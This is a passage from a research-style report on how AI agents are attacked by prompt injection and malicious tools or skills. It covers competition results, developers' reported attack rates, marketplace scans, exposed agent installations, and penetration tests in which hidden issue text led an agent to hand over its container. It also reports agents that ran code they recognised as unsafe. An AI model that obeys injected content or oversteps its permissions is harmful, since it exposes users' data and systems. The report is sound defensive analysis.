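Players could switch freely between models and scenarios, and they made 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Opus 4.5. The kind of attempts players make can change a model's attack success rate, though a larger number alone does not raise it. One player may find a template that beats a model and reuse it for easy successes in twenty more scenarios, while another may lower a different model's rate by spending 200 attempts on the hardest scenario. The success counts for several models rose faster after some 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because players were reusing attacks that had worked.

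Gray Swan gave the models random names that differed between players, so nobody could knowingly target a particular company's models. Most models faced a similar number of people (130 to 160), and the paper finds no clear link between that number and ASR. But some models may have faced more skilled people than others, and a small group produced a large share of the attacks. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round, when players had already had time to learn. OpenAI's o3 also joined the 2025 challenge late, which may have inflated its ASR.

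The 95% confidence intervals don't account for any of this. The one for tool use, 4.68% to 4.96%, is too narrow if players often reused one template.

Running the same 2,679 attacks on every model removes the problem of uneven effort. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the worst in the competition, but here its rate of 45% was slightly better than those of Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). This test has its own bias, because most of the attacks were originally used against the weaker models, and the researchers didn't exclude attacks originally used against the model being tested. Still, the Claude models were among the most robust under both methods, and a seventeenfold gap between Opus and Gemini is far too large to be explained by uneven effort. The order of models with similar rates is much less certain.

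The ranking is also harder to interpret because Gray Swan turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper reports that robustness rises with capability within the Claude family, but it compares the smaller Haiku with reasoning on to two larger models with it off. The repeated attacks succeeded somewhat less often against Kimi K2 with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%). If reasoning also helped Haiku, the effect of model size is larger than the results suggest.

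Across all the models, the correlation between attack success rate (ASR) and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, was −0.31 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same GPQA score, but ASRs of 8.5% and 4.8%. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, sees this as a practical reason to hold competitions, since a company can't infer a model's security from its general ability. CAISI also thinks comparing models' ASRs can help users choose between them, which seems right for large differences. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

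### What developers report

Developers also test their own models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's figures are unusually detailed. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports those for Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises the card for Claude Fable 5. The table lists these figures alongside two Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 and one result from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor.

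| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Arena | Competition players | One at a time | Filters off | Successful attempts, hidden from the user in most scenarios | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | Very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | Unclear | At least one success | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | Unclear | 200 | Off | Any success | 0% |
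| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Unclear | 1 | Off | Successful attempts | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Unclear | 200 | Off; on | At least one success | 78.6%; 57.1% |
| Fable 5, coding | Adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | Probably successful attempts | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, browser | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic's own software | Successes across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | Unclear | At least one success | 2.0% |
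| Fable 5.2, FrontierBreach | Generated from known attack chains | k = 5 | Unclear | Successful test cases | 10.0% |

Results are comparable when they come from the same test. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the adaptive coding attacks, the rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5. Both declines are good evidence of progress between models, but neither predicts how often an attack on a real user would work.

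Comparisons between tests can easily mislead. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in coding, and the later Opus 4.8 had 2.09%. It is more likely that the attacks had improved or the scenarios had changed than that Anthropic had made its coding agent easier to hijack. Opus 5's rate was 0% in the browser, 2.0% on Gray Swan's test and 10.0% on FrontierBreach. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counted once, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the 0% result would be 2.8%.

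The figures for screen use with and without safeguards can be compared, but they may rest on very few cases. The rates, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, match 11 and 8 out of 14. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios, the safeguards made a difference in three, which could be chance. At 200 attempts, Opus 4.6 was hijacked in more than half of the scenarios with or without safeguards, so the safeguards alone are not enough for a user who lets such an agent read hostile pages all day.

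Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

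OpenAI has automated much of the attacker's work. *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its other models before wide release. OpenAI says it did this because human red-teaming doesn't scale and its latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests. A model like this can try far more attacks than 464 people. But if a developer trains a model to resist one automated attacker and then reports results against the same attacker, the model will look more robust than it is. The human competitions are a useful check on this, because their players have no reason to attack in the way that GPT-Red does.

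### FrontierBreach and the current models

FrontierBreach tests recent models from all three leading developers against the same attacks. PromptArmor took professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval and used software to add malicious content based on attack chains that its staff had found in real products. For example, an agent might analyse a bond portfolio while the attacker tries to steal data or lock files for ransom. Fixed checks determine whether the attack worked. All models ran at medium reasoning effort.

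| Model | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The Gemini models come first here, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the Arena. Google has clearly improved its models. Gray Swan's repeated attacks point the same way, since Gemini 3 Pro followed 16% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%. OpenAI's rate also fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. (The newer GPT-6.2 Astra isn't on the leaderboard.)

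PromptArmor advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. Security vendors benefit when models look vulnerable and developers benefit when they look safe, so neither chooses attacks neutrally. The ranking of the models is more informative than the rates, unless the attacks were developed mainly against one company's models.

Even the order of the top four is uncertain. Every percentage on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, which is consistent with 42 test cases run five times each. If that is what "k = 5" means, Gemini 4 Carbon's five successes could all come from a single case, and Fable 5.2's 21 from as few as five cases. The published intervals for those two models don't overlap, but they may be too narrow if they don't account for successes clustering in a few cases.

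## Scans, penetration tests and incidents in deployed agents

In all the tests described so far, researchers set up the agents they attacked. Researchers have to examine software already in use to find out how many malicious skills people can install, or how many agents a stranger can reach over the internet. They scan marketplaces and the internet, test commercial products with permission, and collect reports of flaws. Some of the resulting counts are very large and easy to misinterpret.

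### Tools that share an agent with a malicious one

In *Les Dissonances*, a paper at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues tested whether a malicious tool could interfere with an honest one in the same agent, using real tools from the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. For example, an attacker might publish a helper tool described as preparing the input for a popular search tool. The agent then calls the helper before each search, and the helper can copy or change the user's query. In one run, an agent needed Netflix's share price, and the malicious tool made it look up Nike's instead.

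Their scanner, Chord, automates the whole attack. It reads a target tool's description and uses GPT-4o to write ordinary requests and two malicious companion tools, one meant to run just before the target and one just after. Chord tries each companion five times, with a different request and a fresh agent each time. If fewer than three trials succeed, it revises the companion's description and tries again. It then tests whether the companion can obtain the target's data (harvesting) or alter the target's input or results (polluting). A target counts as vulnerable if the attack works in at least one of five rounds in either position.

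The researchers collected 281 tools and ran 66 of them, leaving out those that needed a paid account or a complicated setup. Companions hijacked the agent's sequence of tools for 50 of the 66 (the reported 75%), harvested data from 48 and polluted 45. The paper's results show that the last two figures are out of all 66 tools, though its introduction seems to give them as shares of the hijacked tools.

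One success in five trials is a low threshold for counting a tool as vulnerable. If every trial had an independent 20% chance of success, a tool would have an 89% chance of meeting it after ten trials, five in each position. But most of the hijacked tools were hijacked in far more than 20% of trials. The median success rate was 100% for companions that ran first.

Every trial behind the 75% starts with the malicious companion already installed, as in the benchmarks of poisoned tool descriptions. The attack works because the model chooses tools by their descriptions, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of tools contain a bug, and the developer of the honest tool may have nothing to fix. Success also depends heavily on the backbone model. With the same malicious LangChain tools, companions that ran first succeeded 75.2% of the time on GPT-4o, 57.9% on GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% on Llama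 4 Scout, which often got the order of the steps wrong. All three are well behind current models, so we can't infer from the study how often such a companion would succeed against a new agent.

In a smaller test on ten tools, four existing defences reduced the hijacking rate for companions that ran first from 78% to between 60% and 77%. Li and colleagues explain that such defences check for content that doesn't fit the user's task, but a companion that prepares a search query does fit it.

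### Where the 26% figure comes from

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) flagged 8,126 of 31,132 public skills, or 26.1%, as containing a vulnerability. They collected the skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that serve coding agents such as Claude Code. Writers on agent security often cite the figure, and in the survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang and colleagues credit it to Cisco and use it as evidence about OpenClaw's skills. But it can't include any skills from OpenClaw's own marketplace, ClawHub, which opened only at the end of January 2026, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*.

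Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and anything that could be either. They assigned a severity to each of 14 patterns in advance and rated each skill by the most severe pattern it contained.

| Worst pattern | Skills | Share of all skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 1,619 | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, disguised code, collection of passwords and keys |
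| Medium severity | 2,522 | 8.1% | Data sent to an outside address, use of administrator rights |
| Low severity | 3,985 | 12.8% | Outside code with no fixed version, excessive permissions |

Almost half of the flagged skills have only low-severity patterns. An outside package with no fixed version is a weakness because an attacker who takes over the package can change what the skill runs, but many honest developers make this mistake.

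The 5.2% isn't a count of malicious skills either, although the paper's abstract says those patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. When the researchers reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. Legitimate tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) also need to read credentials and search for sensitive files. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in one sample, but the researchers estimate that only 21.4% had real vulnerabilities.

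The 26% figure is a fairly good estimate of the share of skills that deserve a closer look. On 200 skills that two researchers labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. The false alarms and missed skills nearly cancel out, so the corrected estimate is 26.5%. About 17% of the skills in the original crawl had disappeared before the researchers could analyse them, and malicious ones may have been more likely to disappear.

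### Counting malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, began with 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. A single actor had published more than half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

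The true number is probably higher, because each run lasted no more than 60 seconds. The researchers later checked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. At that rate, they would have missed about 80 malicious skills. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired within 60 seconds. It is unclear how many of those would have done any harm, so 157 is a firm minimum but a poor estimate of the total.

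A scanner that checks only code would miss most of the problems in these skills. Of the 632 vulnerabilities the researchers labelled, 84.2% were in the instruction file the agent reads and 8.5% in scripts.

Other studies have scanned different marketplaces. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers three and counts security tools separately from skills that conceal a harmful purpose. The table also includes Koi Security's first audit of ClawHub, which *ASTELD* cites.

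| Study | Skills scanned | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with a concealed purpose | 0.06% |
| Koi Security, ClawHub only | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |

Koi Security's share is more than 40 times the next highest. It audited a new marketplace during ClawHavoc, an attack campaign to which later reports attributed 1,184 malicious skills. A few attackers can produce such numbers by uploading the same skill repeatedly. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) rely on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent must install first. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, counting copies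 under new names separately. Its researchers ran out of time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

Installations would matter more to users than uploads, but download figures are a poor substitute for installation counts. MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration in which a poisoned skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, partly because flaws in the marketplace's interface made it look trustworthy.

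### Reachable, vulnerable and compromised

An internet scanner sends connection requests to large numbers of addresses and records the responses. OpenClaw's gateway normally listens on port 18789, but other programs can use that port too, so the scanner compares each response with a fingerprint, such as a page title or a pattern in the security certificate. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* matched the title of OpenClaw's control page and found 21,639 installations on 31 January 2026. Most required an access token before a visitor could see or do anything.

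A count of reachable installations is therefore weak evidence of how many an attacker could take over. Figures from a February scan by the security company SecurityScorecard, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, illustrate the difference.

| Type of count | Meaning | How researchers establish it | February scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The installation answers a stranger's connection request | Matching the response to a fingerprint | 40,214 |
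| Vulnerable | An attacker could run code on the machine through a known flaw | Usually by checking the software version or settings | 12,812 |
| Compromised | An attacker has got in | Evidence from the machine or its traffic | No direct count |

The scan also linked 549 installations to earlier breach activity. That doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw, since the earlier breach may have involved other software. Anyone who finds an installation with no authentication can use it without exploiting a software flaw. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS, reported more than 900 such installations when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot.

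### The 500,000 and the 15,000

People often quote two figures together, 500,000 reachable OpenClaw installations and 15,000 that attackers could exploit. They come from different sources.

The 15,000 comes from a later stage of SecurityScorecard's February scan. HEAL Security reports about 15,200 installations open to remote code execution and 42,900 addresses. Dividing one by the other gives 35.4%, the share of deployments that SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes as vulnerable. (Infosecurity Magazine's account of the earlier snapshot has 63% of deployments as vulnerable, presumably under a broader definition.)

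The figure of 500,000 comes from an interview that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks gave VentureBeat at a conference. According to Claw Times, he searched Censys's database during the interview and said the result was "almost half a million", up from 230,000 a week earlier. VentureBeat's table, which nextcoreenews (2026) reproduces, dates the search to 24 March. Neither account gives the search terms.

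One week later, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a post on the independent blog CyberDesserts, searched the same database and found 63,070 live installations. Its published query required a recent response that Censys had identified as OpenClaw on one of four ports. An 87% fall within a week seems very unlikely, so Maor's search probably also matched other hosts or old records. The blog's query may be too narrow, since it misses installations on other ports. Even so, 63,070 is the better figure for late March because others can check the method.

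SecurityScorecard's own numbers from February indicate that about a third of installations were exploitable, not the 3% that comes from dividing 15,000 by 500,000.

Other counts differ because of their time span or their purpose. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight observed more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February, some of which may have been online for only a day. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted only installations exposed to one flaw and found more than 17,500 on 3 February.

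None of these scans covers local model servers, the programs that some users run to host the backbone model themselves. A model server listens on its own port and has a different fingerprint, so its exposure needs a separate count. The scans also miss agents on home networks and behind private tunnels. None of them would find the email assistant on the laptop, but a stranger could still send it a malicious email.

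### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

A scan can't show what happens after an attacker gets in. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary products.

One product was an assistant for GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs in posts called issues. When a project's owner tags an issue, the assistant looks for the cause and can propose a fix. The other was a platform on which customers build their own agents, with tools that run Python code on the provider's servers. The testers had the GitHub assistant's source code and a separate copy of the system to attack. They believe a determined outsider could have worked out the same information.

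| Stage | GitHub assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | The developers treated the owner's tag as consent to anything the agent did | A debugging page ran customers' code without involving the model |
| Model inference | The model often believed a false bug report over the code in front of it | The model recognised code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway |
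| Tool calls | Some permitted commands could start forbidden ones | The platform barely restricted what code could do |
| External resources | An issue could contain instructions that were invisible on the page | Not needed for the attack |
| Execution | The container could reach the internet and copies of other customers' code | The container had open network access, held internal certificates and kept data from earlier runs |

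In the GitHub test, a stranger with permission only to open issues could reach the provider's servers. The stranger wrote an issue with hidden instructions, and an owner who saw nothing wrong tagged it. The model then requested commands that passed the filter and gave the testers control of the container. Failed attempts also helped, because the assistant posted detailed replies that an attacker could use to improve the next attempt.

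Only some of these weaknesses are specific to language models. A conventional program wouldn't obey a sentence in a bug report or trust the report over the code. But security engineers have known for decades about command filters that miss dangerous options, containers with too much access, and secrets left on servers. On the agent-building platform, the testers could run code through the debugging page without having to persuade the model, so a more robust model wouldn't have stopped them. Better isolation would have limited the damage in both products.

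The provider's monitoring didn't raise an alarm over the GitHub attack because it checked for unusual activity from outside, and the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. The development team had assumed that infrastructure safe for ordinary applications would also be safe for an agent.

Eykholt and colleagues then reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 to see whether agents had become more secure. They found many more defences than in the 2025 products, including allow-lists for contacts, plugins and tools. But the rules for which list takes precedence are so complicated that an owner can easily weaken a defence by accident. They also point out that, with the sandbox off, the agent can change its own configuration, so an injected instruction could in theory switch off the protections. This was a design review, and they don't report carrying out that attack. Comparing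 an open-source assistant with two older commercial products can't really show whether agents have improved; the team would have to test the same two products again.

### Three vulnerabilities from 2026

Three published vulnerabilities show how faults at different stages can give an attacker the same kind of control.

*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* searched for CVE-2026-25253, a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE dates it to 1 February 2026. An attacker who got the owner to open a malicious web page could run code on the machine that hosted OpenClaw. *ASTELD* describes the flaw as a hijacking of the gateway's web connection and gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10. The fault was in input handling, where the gateway accepted a connection it should have refused, and the damage occurred at execution. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer,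 but this doesn't necessarily stop attacks of this type because the owner's browser runs on that computer. Oasis Security, a company whose work Wang and colleagues cite, reported that a web page could take over a locally deployed OpenClaw agent while the owner was simply browsing.

The security company Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw, together called Claw Chain. The most severe, rated 9.6 out of 10, is a timing fault in the OpenShell sandbox, so it belongs to the execution stage. According to ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, an attacker could combine the four to steal data and install a backdoor. OpenClaw released a patch on 23 April 2026, which owners needed even if they had turned on the sandbox as a precaution. The same notice puts the number of OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet at between 65,000 and 180,000, but this again counts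 all reachable machines, whether or not they are vulnerable.

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security published a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the assistant started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was genuine. Another browser extension could fake the click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This is a fault in input handling, and the attacker didn't need to inject a prompt. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, since the assistant would then read the data silently.

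### What gets reported

These cases may suggest that ordinary software faults are a bigger danger to agents than prompt injection, and larger collections of reports seem to support this. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts 521 weaknesses in OpenClaw from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Faulty access control accounts for 35.3%, exposed data or interfaces for 18.4%, and injection of any kind for 16.7%.

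But people report only what they notice and think worth reporting. An owner can see that a control page is open to the internet, but has nothing to report when an injection succeeds without leaving a trace in the agent's reply. Players in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena achieved thousands of such injections. Security researchers also publish attacks that work and seldom mention the products they failed to break. OpenClaw probably appears so often partly because anyone can read its code, while companies can fix faults in private products without telling anyone.

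OpenClaw's advisories show how much such counts depend on researchers' effort. Of the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues analysed, 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended on 16 February. Another 150 followed in less than two weeks, and 247 more by mid-April. After the audit, the component that decides which commands may run had the most known flaws, but by April the gateway and the messaging channels had overtaken it. These changes came from more people looking in different places, not from developers adding hundreds of new flaws in ten weeks.

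Reports of actual break-ins are rarer and harder to check. A VentureBeat account, reproduced by nextcoreenews, describes a chief executive whose OpenClaw installation gave an attacker a ready-made collection of information. The company's security team could not find out how many other installations its staff were running. A case like this shows that such a breach can happen, but not how often, because the number of similar installations that escaped attack is unknown.

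The patch of 23 April ended the Claw Chain problem only for owners who installed it. Claw Times reports that OpenClaw has no central way to update installations, so each administrator has to do it by hand. Repeating the same version scan every week after a patch would show how quickly administrators install it and give a value for the patch half-life that Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed.

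## Hosted and local deployments compared

A provider can patch a hosted agent for every customer at once, whereas the owners of local agents have to install each patch themselves. Local deployment also has advantages, and many popular products combine hosted and local deployment.

### Who controls each stage

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) classifies LLM systems by whether they run on a company's premises, in a cloud, on the user's device or across several of these. The table describes a typical personal assistant in three arrangements, though individual products vary.

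| Stage and question | Harness and model on the user's machine | Harness on the user's machine, hosted model | Harness and model on a provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling: who can reach it? | People the owner admits, and anyone whose emails or pages the agent reads | The same | The same, and anyone who takes over the user's account with the provider |
| Model inference: who updates the model? | The owner, who can also keep an old version | The model provider | The agent's provider |
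| Tool calls: who sets permissions? | The owner | The owner | The provider, with some choices left to the user |
| External resources: where do credentials lie? | On the user's machine | On the user's machine, including a key for the model provider | On the provider's servers |
| Execution: what can a compromise reach? | The owner's files, accounts and perhaps home network | The same | The agent's container, the connected accounts and, if isolation fails, other customers' data |
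| All stages: who keeps the logs? | The owner | The owner, while the model provider may record model calls | The provider |
| All stages: what can an outside evaluator inspect? | Potentially everything, if the code and weights are open | The harness and its effects, but only the model's inputs and outputs | Mostly replies and visible effects |

In all three arrangements, a stranger can put text into the assistant's context by emailing it, so there is little reason to expect that moving the harness will change how often the model follows injected instructions. Moving it mainly changes what the attacker can do once the model follows them.

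Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that OpenClaw stores transcripts and session state and can use browser sessions where the owner is already logged in. An attacker who controls such an agent may not need a password. A hosted agent can normally use only the accounts that the user has connected, but its provider holds the same kind of access for many customers. Moia and colleagues warn that data can leak between users who share a model unless the provider keeps their contexts apart. Separate instances can be safer but cost more. IBM's penetration testers have already found copies of other customers' code within reach of a hosted agent's container.

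The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on what the evaluator can see. In RAS-Eval, a checker that used only the tool calls missed most of the successful attacks carried out through hidden skill code. Someone testing a hosted product from outside may see even less. A low ASR for a hosted agent could therefore be partly due to successful attacks that the tester could not detect.

### Mixed arrangements

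A local harness that calls a hosted model sends the provider a new context on every pass through the loop. For the email assistant, that context includes the text of the messages, its saved notes and the results of its tool calls. The provider may filter out some attacks. It can also replace or retire the model, which makes the owner's earlier test results out of date even if nothing on the laptop has changed.

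Some local products also depend on a company's servers for their input. According to Wang and colleagues, a WeChat message to QClaw passes through a Tencent gateway before it reaches the program on the user's desktop. KimiClaw's bridge to a local OpenClaw installation goes further by putting a terminal and a file browser on a web page. An attacker who took over the user's Kimi account could presumably use that terminal without injecting a prompt, so the user has to protect the web account as well as the computer.

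A developer can also split the model between the user's device and another machine. The device computes the first layers and sends the resulting activations, which are long lists of numbers, to the other machine, which finishes the calculation. The text never leaves the device in readable form, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that an attacker who intercepts the activations may be able to reconstruct it. They suggest adding noise to the activations, although too much would make the model's answers worse. Splitting the model protects the text less than running the whole model on the device.

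### One comparison with two opposite results

The 205-case test of OpenClaw and its variants allows a direct comparison of local and hosted products. OpenClaw, QClaw and AutoClaw run on the user's machine, while ArkClaw, MaxClaw and KimiClaw are cloud services.

| Comparison | Successful attacks, local | Successful attacks, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Three products of each kind | 255 of 615 (41.5%) | 178 of 615 (28.9%) |
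| Kimi-K2.5 as the backbone model in both | OpenClaw: 50 of 205 (24.4%) | KimiClaw: 84 of 205 (41.0%) |

Hosted products look safer than the local product, OpenClaw, in the pooled comparison, which uses OpenClaw's results with GPT-5.4 mini, but they look less safe when both sides use the same backbone model.

The order reverses because the second comparison leaves out four products. It drops two local products, QClaw and AutoClaw, on which 52.4% of attacks succeeded, and two hosted ones, ArkClaw and MaxClaw, on which 22.9% did. Wang and colleagues report testing QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw with GLM-4.6V, but name no model for ArkClaw or MaxClaw. The pooled gap may therefore come from the models, the harnesses or the companies' safety rules as easily as from where the software runs. The operating systems may also differ, since the examples for AutoClaw are Windows commands and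 most of the others are for Linux.

A standard significance test on the 1,230 results would be misleading. It would make the pooled gap look far too large to be chance, but whether a deployment is hosted or local varies only between products, and there are only six products. They can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and four of those splits give a gap at least as large as the observed 77 successes, so an arbitrary split would quite often produce a similar gap.

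The comparison with Kimi-K2.5 removes one major confounder. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 26 percentage points, so the two products probably differ. But they differ in more than location. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's harness, which they believe coordinates tools more deeply and restricts them less, though they did not test those features separately. The environment could matter as well, because one of KimiClaw's successes was downloading a container image, which only works on a machine with the right software installed.

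Which product was more vulnerable also depended on the type of attack. KimiClaw exceeded OpenClaw by the most in lateral movement (8 successful attacks against 1), resource development (8 against 2), execution (6 against 0) and discovery (20 against 14). In the 29 cases that involved reading credentials or sending data out, attacks succeeded seven times on OpenClaw and twice on KimiClaw. KimiClaw's web page refuses to send messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path of a system password file, which may have blocked some of these attacks. The difference could also be due to chance, because the numbers are small. An owner who worries mainly about stolen passwords might still reasonably prefer KimiClaw, despite its higher overall ASR.

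The same successful attack can do different amounts of harm in local and hosted deployments, although the test counts it as one success in either case. An attacker who gets an agent to list the network's devices learns about the owner's home if the agent runs on a laptop, but probably about the provider's container if it runs in the cloud.

This also may not have been a comparison of hosted and local deployments. Wang and colleagues classify KimiClaw as a cloud service but also describe its bridge to a local installation, and they give a single set of results. If they tested KimiClaw through the bridge, both agents were local deployments.

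### A model built for the user's own hardware

None of these results isolates the effect of moving the model onto the user's machine. An owner who moves it must choose a model that fits, which rules out the closed models that resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's competitions. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026) presents an open-weight model for agents on consumer computers. Meta trained the model partly by having it imitate the much larger Muse Spark.

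Meta also trained Muse Glimmer to resist indirect prompt injection. Muse Spark generated example runs containing attacks, and Meta discarded those in which the agent obeyed the attacker, refused a legitimate task or failed to finish it. Later reinforcement learning penalised the model for carrying out an attacker's action and rewarded it for completing the user's task and for recognising in its reasoning that content was untrusted.

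The table compares it with two open-weight models of similar size. The injection test is Siren AgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo. CIMemories tests whether a model shares personal information appropriately. A violation is an inappropriate disclosure, and coverage measures how much of the necessary information the model shares.

| Measure | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
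| Injection: ASR@5 (lower is better) | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| Injection: utility | 94.2% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
| CIMemories: violations (lower is better) | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| CIMemories: coverage | 64.8% | 53.0% | 66.9% |

ASR@5 normally means the share of cases in which at least one of five attempts succeeds. If that is the meaning here, the average success rate of a single attempt on Muse Glimmer is between 5.7%, if one attempt succeeded in each vulnerable case, and 28.4%, if all five did. Comparing the 28.4% with a hosted model's single-attempt rate would exaggerate the difference.

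Muse Glimmer did clearly better than Qwen3.6-27B but, despite its special training, no better than Gemma4-31B. Gemma completed slightly fewer tasks and shared less of the necessary information, so its lower rates may partly reflect caution. None of the three models is robust enough for an owner to rely on it alone. The comparison includes no hosted model, so it can't show how much security an owner gives up by running a model at home.

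More reasoning made almost no difference to Muse Glimmer's injection results. Meta tested four reasoning levels, from low to extra high. ASR@5 stayed between 27.8% and 29.9%, and utility did not change. In the b3 benchmark, by contrast, reasoning made most models less vulnerable. Someone with a slow computer could apparently turn down Muse Glimmer's reasoning without making injection much more likely to succeed, though the model would do worse at difficult work.

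### Effects of compression

At full precision, Muse Glimmer's weights take up 55.7 gigabytes, too much for a graphics card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Developers make such models fit through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Huang and colleagues give the usual formula for turning a weight X into a small whole number:

X_q = clip( round(X / S) + Z, q_min, q_max )

S is the size of one step, Z shifts the scale, and the clip function keeps the result within the range the bits can represent. Four bits allow only 16 values. With S = 0.1 and Z = 0, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 3, so the compressed model uses 0.3 for both.

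Huang and colleagues argue that these rounding errors can weaken a model's safety. After rounding, the model might comply with a request that the original would narrowly refuse, and the errors in successive layers could amplify an attacker's small changes to the input. They are also concerned that pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant, may remove those that support refusals if the method mostly measures general language ability.

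Their experiment covers only quantisation and doesn't clearly support the argument. They sent ten harmful requests to six small models at full precision and again at four bits. The table leaves out Llama-3.2-3B, which refused eight of the ten requests both times, because the version they used was already compressed to four bits in both tests.

| Model | Refusals out of 10, full precision | Refusals out of 10, four bits |
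|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 3 |
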